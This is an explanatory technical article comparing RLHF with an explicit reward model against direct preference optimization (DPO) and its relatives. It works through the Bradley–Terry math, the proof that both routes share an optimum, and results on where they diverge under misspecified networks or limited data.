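# Aligning language models with and without an explicit reward model

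## Learning from human comparisons with and without a reward model

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but at this stage it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and, usually, on comparisons after that. In each comparison, a person, or now often another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one, which is a large part of why comparisons became common.

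Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. The two-stage method first trains a separate reward model to score any answer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Many papers reserve the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this method. A direct method trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Researchers have debated ever since whether omitting the reward model loses anything useful.

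### One prompt and two answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition November 2026) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One possible reply is blunt advice to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply opens with sympathy, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. If a person compares the two and prefers the warmer reply, that judgement is stored with the prompt and both replies as one item of training data.

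The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words and pieces of words). The reference model is a fixed model, normally a copy of the policy from before training on the comparisons. Both methods use it to measure how much the policy has changed.

To get from "this reply is better" to numbers, both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

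P(warm preferred to blunt) = σ(r(warm) − r(blunt)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the warm reply has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt reply 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks the warm reply. About one person in four would still pick the blunt one. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people, since it puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale. Lambert calls it a useful approximation.

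### The two-stage method

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number. Developers train it with this loss, averaged over all the stored comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. If the model gives the warm reply 1.5 and the blunt reply 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. No one has to specify the correct score for any answer. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen, and the second stage depends on this.

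In that second stage the policy trains towards high scores, with a charge for moving away from the reference model:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, taken over answers the policy produces. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy gives the warm reply four times the probability the reference model does, the penalty on that reply is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so a score of 1.5 counts as 1.36. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

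Early two-stage training mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. The policy generates fresh answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more probable when the outcome is better than predicted and less probable when it is worse. To limit the size of each step, it stops a good token from affecting the update once the token's probability exceeds its earlier probability by more than a set margin. The updated policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

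PPO needs at least four models in memory, according to *Efficient RLHF* (2023). The policy and value models are trained, while the reference and reward models stay frozen. The best-known early recipe of this kind is OpenAI's for InstructGPT in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

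### DPO

DPO keeps the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the reference model, and drops nearly everything else. In place of a reward model's score it uses an implicit reward that anyone can compute from the policy's own probabilities:

implicit reward of y = β × log(policy's probability of y / reference model's probability of y)

DPO's implicit reward is the same quantity that the two-stage method subtracts as a penalty. DPO can use it as a reward because, at the best possible policy, the penalty on each answer equals its reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the reward-model loss given above, so training changes the policy directly.

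If β is again 0.1, and training has made the warm reply four times as probable as under the reference model and the blunt reply a quarter as probable, the implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.14. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap of 0.28 into a 57 per cent chance that a person prefers the warm reply. For a 73 per cent chance, the gap must be 1, so the odds of the warm reply over the blunt one must be about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Small changes per token can produce a factor that large, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Raising the probability of each of a hundred tokens by 10.5 per cent makes the whole answer roughly 22,000 times as probable.

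Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate. The procedure resembles ordinary supervised training. Each step runs both stored answers through the policy and the reference model, then uses the resulting probabilities to update the policy. Training requires only these two models, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

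DPO uses the language model itself as a reward model instead of training a separate one. Lambert thinks it is a common misunderstanding that DPO involves no reward model at all, and the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", supports him.

### What the extra models cost

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a model in training needs 18 bytes of memory per parameter, because training stores much more than the weights, and that a frozen model needs 2. DPO uses one trained model and one frozen model, so it needs 20 bytes per parameter, or about 140 GB for a policy with seven billion parameters. PPO uses two of each, so it needs 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 GB, if all four models are the same size.

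Of the 20 extra bytes, the value model takes 18 and the reward model 2. On these figures, nine tenths of the saving from DPO comes from having no value model, although people often attribute the saving to having no reward model. Developers can save a little more memory with DPO by computing the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then unloading that model. Lambert says that this halves peak memory, but by the byte count above it would save only a tenth, so the true figure must depend on what else is in memory at the time.

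PPO and DPO differ in computing time partly because PPO generates new answers during training. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this step as the main bottleneck in PPO. DPO trains on answers that already exist, so the hardware can process all their tokens together. However, DPO has no direct way to try out behaviour that its dataset does not contain.

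### Relatives of both methods

Four of DPO's many variants come up often. IPO (identity preference optimization) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers, so that the policy does not overfit by widening the gap indefinitely. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) draws on prospect theory from psychology to treat each answer as a gain or a loss against a baseline, which removes the need for pairs. SimPO (simple preference optimization) averages the log-probability over the length of the answer and uses no reference model. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also uses no reference model, and combines imitation of the preferred answer with a small penalty on the rejected one. Lambert thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

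The most important variant of PPO is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. GRPO removes PPO's value model. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the other three less probable.

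GRPO's rewards can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code. Such a program provides an explicit reward that isn't learned, so GRPO with a checking program belongs with PPO among the methods that use an explicit reward. It can be confused with methods like DPO because it keeps no reward model in memory, and the *Technical Survey* accordingly gives GRPO the same 20 bytes per parameter as DPO.

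### What the disagreement is about

The case for either method can rest on two properties, guidance and stability. Guidance is how accurately the training signal ranks answers, including answers that no human compared. Stability is whether training gives good results across runs and settings, and does not get worse as it goes on. A method can have one without the other. Training may run smoothly towards the wrong target, or it may collapse whenever someone changes the learning rate, even with an excellent reward model.

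People who favour direct methods mostly argue that they are more stable. In *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from PPO-based training towards methods like DPO, which they attribute to greater stability, efficiency and scalability, especially where feedback is scarce or noisy. They say PPO is sensitive to its settings and to fluctuations in the reward, often fails to keep the length of answers steady, and takes a lot of computation because of its value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with more stable training. Both surveys assess existing literature and report no new training runs, so the reliability of their conclusions depends on the experiments behind them.

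Another argument for direct methods is that they avoid the errors of a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can do a lot of damage to the policy that learns from it. DPO still learns from the same comparisons, however, and its implicit reward may have errors of its own.

Other researchers think those errors are worse. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, say that methods with an implicit reward are generally worse at reward modelling than explicit reward models. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out" despite the trouble they cause, and that DPO comes out "a hair behind" in several comparisons. He still advises most practitioners to start with direct methods. One of the two main reasons he reports for the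 gap is that DPO learns from answers that earlier or different models wrote, whereas PPO learns from what the current policy has just produced. This difference is unrelated to how well a reward ranks answers.

If that is right, much of the argument over reward models may really concern something else. Ordinary PPO and ordinary DPO differ in two ways at once, in the kind of reward and in where the answers come from:

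| | Fixed data | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | A reward model scores or filters stored answers, and the policy trains on the result | PPO; GRPO, with a reward model or a checking program |
| Implicit reward | DPO and its variants on stored comparisons | Online DPO, on pairs that the current policy has just generated |

Researchers usually compare the top right cell of this grid with the bottom left. When PPO performs better, the reason could be the reward model, the fresh answers, or the combination, since a reward model can score thousands of new answers that no person has time to read. Repeating the comparison between the same two methods can't separate these explanations. To find out whether an explicit reward is needed, researchers also have to test the other two cells. Zhong and colleagues describe existing work that fits the top left cell, in which a reward model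 filters a dataset and the policy then trains on what remains.

Methods in the bottom right are harder to keep free of an explicit reward model. Online DPO has only the implicit reward in its loss, but someone or something must decide which of two newly generated answers is better. A reward model often makes that decision, in which case the explicit reward affects training through the data.

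## The proof that both routes can reach the same model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO algebraically from the objective of the two-stage method, rather than presenting it as an approximation to that method. They proved that, under a few assumptions, a policy's own probabilities can take the place of any reward model. Many later objections to DPO are objections to one of those assumptions.

A prompt with three possible answers can illustrate every step of the proof. The reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, answer B 0.4 and answer C 0.1. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so people tend to like C best, although the reference model rarely produces it. The penalty weight β is 1.

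### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose we know the rewards. The two-stage objective is then the policy's average reward minus its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy that copies the reference model has an average reward of 0.6 and a KL divergence of zero, so it scores 0.6. A policy that always answers C has an average reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.30, so it scores −0.30. The best policy lies between these two.

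To find it, Rafailov and colleagues give every answer y a weight, which is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). The sum of the weights is the normalising constant, Z. (The prompt is the same throughout, so the formulas here omit it.)

Z = sum over all answers y of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1:

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

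To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result back into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is:

objective = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at the policy called "best". In the example, Z is 0.5 + 1.087 + 0.739, or about 2.326:

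| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Best policy | Log of best policy over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.215 | −0.844 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 0.156 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.318 | 1.156 |

This policy scores log 2.326, or 0.844, compared with 0.6 for the reference model. C is now more than three times as probable as before, but B is still the most probable answer because it started out four times as probable as C, and with β at 1, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by only 2.72.

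Developers can't apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens. The two-stage method therefore searches for the best policy by reinforcement learning, even though the solution has a simple form.

### Reading the rewards off the policy

The same formula also works in the other direction. Solved for the reward, it becomes:

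r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

Someone who knew only the two sets of probabilities in the table could compute the last column. Its entries are −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156, which are the true rewards minus log Z. Neighbouring entries differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, because log Z, though unknown, is the same for all three answers.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ only by a constant. For example, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for three responses to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Both sets imply the same Bradley–Terry probabilities. They also lead to the same best policy, because the common factor of e¹⁰ appears in every weight and in Z, and so cancels.

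The main theorem is that every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y)/ref(y)) for some policy π. The last column of the table shows this member for the example. Rewards of this form can therefore represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. The theorem requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every answer nonzero probability, which language models normally do. It also requires that the policy can be any distribution, which a network of limited size can't satisfy exactly.

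### The DPO loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers C to B is σ(r(C) − r(B)). Substituting the formula for the reward turns each r into a log ratio plus β log Z, where Z is the intractable sum. The β log Z terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving σ(1.156 − 0.156) = σ(1), or 0.731. The preference probability therefore depends only on the two models' probabilities for the two answers.

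The best policy is still unknown at this point, so DPO replaces it with the policy in training, π, and fits that policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y₊)/ref(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/ref(y₋)) )

This method can find the best policy without an explicit reward model. Suppose a very large number of people compare answers B and C, and 73.1 per cent choose C while 26.9 per cent choose B. Each vote pushes the chosen answer up relative to the other, with a weight equal to σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are 0 and every vote has a weight of 0.5. C has more votes, so it gains on B.

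As C's implicit reward rises relative to B's, votes for C lose weight and votes for B gain weight. When the gap reaches 1, a vote for C has a weight of 0.269 and a vote for B has a weight of 0.731. The total push is then 0.731 × 0.269 towards C and 0.269 × 0.731 towards B, so the two balance. Comparisons of A and B also balance at a gap of 1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these two gaps allow only one policy, with probabilities of 0.215 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.318 for C.

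Rafailov and colleagues also use Z to explain why PPO can be unstable. Leaving β log Z out of PPO's reward does not change the best policy, but it can make the updates very noisy. PPO's value model can learn a substitute for the missing term, but that model may be hard to train. DPO does not need a substitute. This is a theoretical reason to expect DPO to be more stable, separate from the argument that the two methods share an optimum.

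### Equivalence on a finite dataset

The calculation above assumed an unlimited number of votes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved versions of the result that apply to any finite dataset, regardless of how many comparisons it holds or how well they cover the possible answers.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference model. It replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, and the implicit reward of an answer is its log-probability. The theorem states that the two-stage method and direct training produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy have matching classes, meaning that the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that policies can express through their log-probabilities. It also assumes that every fit and the reinforcement learning stage reach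 their true optimum. Both theorems set the penalty weight to 1, and the proofs assume that each optimum is unique, although Swamy and colleagues say that the argument extends to sets of equally good solutions.

Their second theorem restores the reference model and concludes that the two-stage method gives the same policy as DPO. It needs one more assumption, realisability, which means that the network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies. The network must also be able to represent the policy with the lowest loss when there is no reference model.

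Fitting the reward model and training the policy directly both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same function. Reinforcement learning then minimises the KL divergence between the policy and the ideal policy for that reward. Direct training has already found this ideal policy, and the network can represent it, so both routes produce the same policy.

Suppose that ten people compare B and C and eight choose C, although the expected number under the true probabilities is about seven. A reward model fitted to these votes learns a gap of log(8/2), or 1.386. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of C over B by e^1.386, which is 4, raising them from 0.25 to 1. DPO sets its implicit gap to 1.386 and also ends at odds of 1. The correct odds are 0.68, so both methods are wrong by the same amount. The theorems establish that the methods agree with each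 other, which does not protect either method from bad data.

Matching classes are a fairly realistic assumption, since the two models usually share nearly all of their architecture, as Swamy and colleagues point out. But two functions that correspond exactly may still differ in how hard they are to learn. Suppose A and C both begin with "Well" and B begins with "Try". A reward model scores a finished answer, while the policy must choose the first word before the rest exists. The best policy gives "Well" a probability of 0.533, the sum of its probabilities for A and C. With real answers, that first choice depends on a sum over an enormous number of possible continuations.

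Computing a policy's implicit reward only requires taking logarithms, whereas finding the best policy for a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO still faces the full difficulty of learning a policy, even though its loss looks like a reward model's. When they trained models both ways, the results were not equal, so at least one of the proof's assumptions fails in practice.

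### Whether a reward model can add information

Swamy and colleagues also argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no calculation on a dataset can increase the information the data contain about their source. A reward model is calculated from the comparisons, so it can contain no more information about human preferences than they do, and it may contain less.

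Sampling new answers from the policy can't make up the loss, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons, not from new human preferences. Swamy and colleagues add that, given the reward model, one could in theory compute the best policy without sampling from the current one.

The proof is a strong argument against the idea that reward models create knowledge, but it applies only when both methods start from the same information. A reward model trained on extra comparisons, or built from a more capable language model, can add information that the policy's dataset lacks. A program that runs code and checks the output also adds new information.

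The inequality also leaves open how easily a learner can use the information it has. Swamy and colleagues compare this to solving a Sudoku puzzle. If the printed numbers already determine the solution, filling in a few more squares adds no information but makes the puzzle easier. A reward model might make training easier in a similar way, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### A proposed condition on the equivalence

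Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition. In their account, DPO and the two-stage method optimise the same objective if and only if the best policy gives every preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. In terms of the reference model, the condition is:

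log(ref(y₊)/ref(y₋)) > −(r(y₊) − r(y₋))/β

The three-answer example violates this condition. People prefer C to B, but the log of the reference odds of C over B is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.386, which is below −1. The best policy therefore gives B a probability of 0.467 and C only 0.318. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO should reach a different policy in this case.

It does not. The balance of votes worked out earlier was for this very pair, and it came to rest at the two-stage policy. The loss confirms this. The table shows the average DPO loss for comparisons of B and C at four different odds, first with all the votes and then with only the votes for C:

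| Odds of C over B | Gap in implicit reward | Average loss, all votes | Average loss, votes for C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (reference model) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.68 (two-stage optimum) | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.596 | 0.223 |
| 5.0 | 3 | 0.855 | 0.049 |

When all the votes are counted, the loss is lowest at the two-stage optimum, where B is still more probable than C. Making C as probable as B increases the loss, because the votes of the 26.9 per cent of people who chose B then add more to it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) defines the loss for a whole population in the same way, with each answer winning at its Bradley–Terry rate. It also gives the correspondence between rewards and best policies when the policy is unrestricted, without requiring the best policy to rank answers as people do.

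The last column shows the error in the proof by Yang and colleagues. They try to show that the two-stage optimum does not minimise the DPO loss by shifting some probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one and calculating that the loss falls. But they count only the comparisons that the preferred answer wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which they assume, the other answer sometimes wins, and the shift raises the loss on those comparisons.

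The calculation also doesn't use the violated condition, so it would work for A and C too, where the condition holds and the best policy does put C ahead. The proof would then show that the methods disagree even in cases where, according to the theorem, they agree.

Other parts of the paper support the standard result. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer the best policy ranks higher. Elsewhere they give the same formula for DPO's optimum as for the two-stage optimum. So under Bradley–Terry preferences, with enough data and an unrestricted policy, the equivalence holds without their condition.

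### What the condition does reveal

The paper is more useful as a criticism of the objective that both methods share. If the penalty is strong enough, the best policy can still give a less preferred answer the higher probability because the reference model did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method does this too, and describe it as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 would make C more likely than B, at odds of 1.85 to 1, with either method.

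For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, they find that 45.5 per cent of the preference pairs in their dataset violate the condition. This is probably weaker evidence about the model's judgement than they suggest. The log of the reference odds has a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs, while the reward term that should correct it averages only 0.2. Differences in answer length can easily produce a spread that large. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1 on average, a 340-token answer has a log-probability 40 lower than an equally good 300-token answer.

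In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the model Gemma-7B-IT gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 39 per cent of pairs from one set of human comparisons. Adjusting for answer length raised this to 56 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's optimum lies at an infinite lead for the preferred answer. This is true of a pair with a single label, if the policy is unrestricted. If the only label prefers C to B, every increase in C's lead lowers the loss. However, a reward model fitted to that label has no finite best gap between the two scores either, and a policy fully trained on those scores would also favor C without limit. The paper compares DPO on limited labels with a two-stage method that is given the true reward. In practice both fits stop at a finite gap, and they may stop at different gaps, which is a more realistic way for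 the two methods to differ.

Their claim that DPO's updates are small when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer also points to a practical difficulty. The claim is wrong at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5 whatever the reference model favours, but the weight shrinks as the policy moves towards the preferred answer. If that answer starts 46.7 behind in log-probability and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen below 0.01 by the time the two answers are equally likely. A training run of normal length could well end before then. Yang and colleagues report that under DPO many pairs stay just short of that point.

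Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the preferred answer must gain a larger lead. This changes the objective, and the new one may well be better for some purposes. To test CPO, they spoiled the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. They then trained with DPO and CPO on the remaining comparisons and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. DPO scored 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent at the three levels, and CPO scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent.

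A margin therefore seems to help a good deal when the reference model is poor. But the experiments used only direct training methods, so they cannot show whether a two-stage method would have done better. By the paper's formula, the ideal two-stage policy would also have ranked many rejected answers above the preferred ones.

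## Mathematical results on where the two routes part

The proof that the two-stage method and DPO can both reach the correct policy assumes networks that can represent their targets, training that finds the true optimum, and unlimited comparisons covering every answer. No real training run meets all these conditions. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time and worked out how the two methods differ without each one.

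### When a network cannot represent its target

A network's class is the set of policies or reward functions it can represent. A class is misspecified if it excludes the best policy or the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in all four combinations, with the policy class and the reward class each either misspecified or not. They assumed unlimited preference comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any difference must come from the classes. They scored the final policies by the objective that both methods share, calculated with the true reward.

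| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Tie, and both are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | Two-stage method is at least as good | Either can win, with a tie if the classes match |

The tie at top left is the familiar equivalence between the two routes. A small example from Shi and colleagues' proofs explains the other results. In it, a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1.

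Suppose the policy network is too weak. Its structure forces the implicit reward of answer 3 to lie exactly halfway between those of answers 1 and 2, and it can't make either of those two more than about 55 times as probable as the other. The reward model has no such restriction and learns the true rewards. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy the network can represent. This policy favours one of the two good answers, say answer 1, giving it 87 per cent of the probability, with 12 per cent for answer 3 and 2 per cent for answer 2. It scores 9.9.

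DPO instead selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the votes. People split evenly between answers 1 and 2, and nearly always prefer either of them to answer 3. But if the policy favors answer 1 over answer 3, it must favor answer 3 over answer 2 by the same amount. The preferences for answers 1 and 2 over answer 3 therefore cancel out, and DPO stays at the reference model, which scores 8. A policy can predict votes badly while giving good answers. When its reward model is correct, the two-stage method selects the highest-scoring policy in the class, so DPO can at most equal it.

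When the halfway restriction applies to the reward model and the policy is unrestricted, the same opposing pulls cancel, and the reward model gives all three answers the same score. No change to the policy can then increase the reward, so reinforcement learning returns the reference model, which scores 8. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it finds the best policy, which scores 11.6.

If both networks have the same restriction, they fit the same function to the same votes and end up with the same policy. With true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, for example, both methods give answer 1 a probability of 59 per cent and score 15.6. Online DPO scores 20.3 in the same example. As answer 1 becomes more probable, more of the fresh pairs include it and few compare answer 2 with answer 3. The restricted network can't fit comparisons between answers 2 and 3 alongside the others, so it scores higher when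 they are rare.

Online DPO's advantage here comes more from fresh labels than from the absence of a reward model. It received true preferences on newly generated answers, while the two-stage method used a reward model fitted to the original comparisons. A reward model refitted to the same fresh labels would presumably improve as well.

Fresh sampling doesn't always help, either. Shi and colleagues prove that in the earlier example, with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and a restricted policy, online DPO also stays at the reference model, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO's updates closer to the shared objective.

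When the reward model and the policy are both too weak in different ways, each method wins in some examples. Some of the margins are tiny. In one example, an overly flexible reward model learns rewards of 2, 2 and 0 when the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the policy then overshoots. DPO does better, but only by about 0.000005. A strict inequality in such a theorem proves that a gap exists, but the gap may be far too small to matter.

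It is also hard to tell which cell of the table a real system belongs in, because the smaller model may not be the weaker one. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task at equal size, because it must choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. A small reward model may therefore be adequate where a policy of the same size would not be.

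### How DPO can make a policy worse

In the examples so far, DPO at worst leaves the policy unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example in which DPO makes the policy worse, even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

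Raising θ moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. They can't match the true rewards at any value of θ, because answer 3's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. People's votes on that pair imply a reward gap of 1, and DPO reproduces it by setting βθ to 1. If β is 10, θ rises to 0.1. Answer 1 then has a probability of 36.7 per cent and answer 2 has 30.1 per cent, although people prefer answer 2. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.968. Answer 2 loses probability, even though no one voted against it, because the policy can raise answer 1 above answer 3 only by lowering answer 2.

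The two-stage method, given a reward model that has learned the true rewards, moves θ in the opposite direction. Near the start, raising θ by a small amount lowers the average reward by a third of that amount, so reinforcement learning lowers θ until the KL penalty balances the gain, at about −0.053. The outcome for DPO depends on which pairs people compared:

| Training | θ when β = 10 | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Average reward |
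|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 1.015 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons of 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 1.017 |
| Two-stage method, true rewards known | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 1.018 |

DPO gets close to the right policy when the dataset is balanced, but goes wrong when a restricted policy is trained on very uneven data. The paper describes DPO as a projection that picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, giving more weight to errors on pairs that people compared more often. If the policy can represent the true reward, it can fit every pair exactly, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the pairs compared most often have the most influence on which reward DPO picks.

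The two-stage result also assumes unlimited data. The reward model has to learn how good answer 2 is from the few comparisons that include it, and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons may contain only a few dozen of those. A reward model with the halfway restriction would go wrong in exactly the same way as DPO.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the fix proposed in the same paper, adds an adjustable number to each stored answer's implicit reward during training. These numbers can account for the parts of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint, they could also account for everything else, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that pushes them towards values that, if used as rewards, would leave the starting policy unchanged.

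In the three-answer example, answers 1 and 2 must therefore get the same extra number, because a small change in θ takes from one what it gives to the other. Adding 1.5 to both and nothing to answer 3 leaves implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can supply exactly with θ = −0.05. The totals are 1, 2 and 0, which fit every pair, so it no longer matters which pairs people compared most.

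The argument relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. AuxDPO still outperformed DPO in experiments with real language models. Llama-3.1-8B began with 25.4 per cent accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions across many subjects. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO reached 52.0 per cent. The experiments compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so they don't show whether it matches two-stage training.

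AuxDPO needs no separate reward network, but it restores the ability, which DPO removed, to store information about reward that the policy can't represent. This suggests that a reward model is useful in this case because it is independent of the policy's structure.

### When comparisons are limited

The two routes can differ even when both networks can represent their targets, if people have made only a limited number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which learning a reward model takes far fewer comparisons than training without one. Each answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first token is a weighted sum of d features. The reward is sparse, meaning that only k of the weights are nonzero. For example, a phone buyer who cares only about price and battery life has sparse preferences.

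The reward model has to learn k weights, but the policy has to learn d, because its target for the opening token also includes the value of possible continuations, which depends on all d features in this construction. With n comparisons, DPO's squared error in predicting reward gaps is of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits sparsity can achieve an error of order (k log d)/n.

To see what this means, take 1,000 features and 10 million comparisons, and ignore the constants in the bounds:

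| Method | 10 features matter | 50 features matter |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, d/n | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| Reward model, exhaustive search, k log d / n | 0.000007 | 0.000035 |
| Reward model, efficient method, √(k log d / n) | 0.0026 | 0.0059 |

The reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's with 10 relevant features, but only about 3 times smaller with 50. Restoring the omitted constants could easily erase a threefold difference. The second column is probably more realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a good reward model can be built from 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of a pretrained model's features.

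A bigger problem in the last row is that the exhaustive search has to consider every possible set of relevant features, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. The efficient alternative has a much weaker guarantee. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n requires n to be at least about d² log d, or roughly 7 million in this example, and throughout that range the efficient method's guarantee is worse than DPO's. The efficient method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem establishes an advantage only for the exhaustive search, which is infeasible at this scale.

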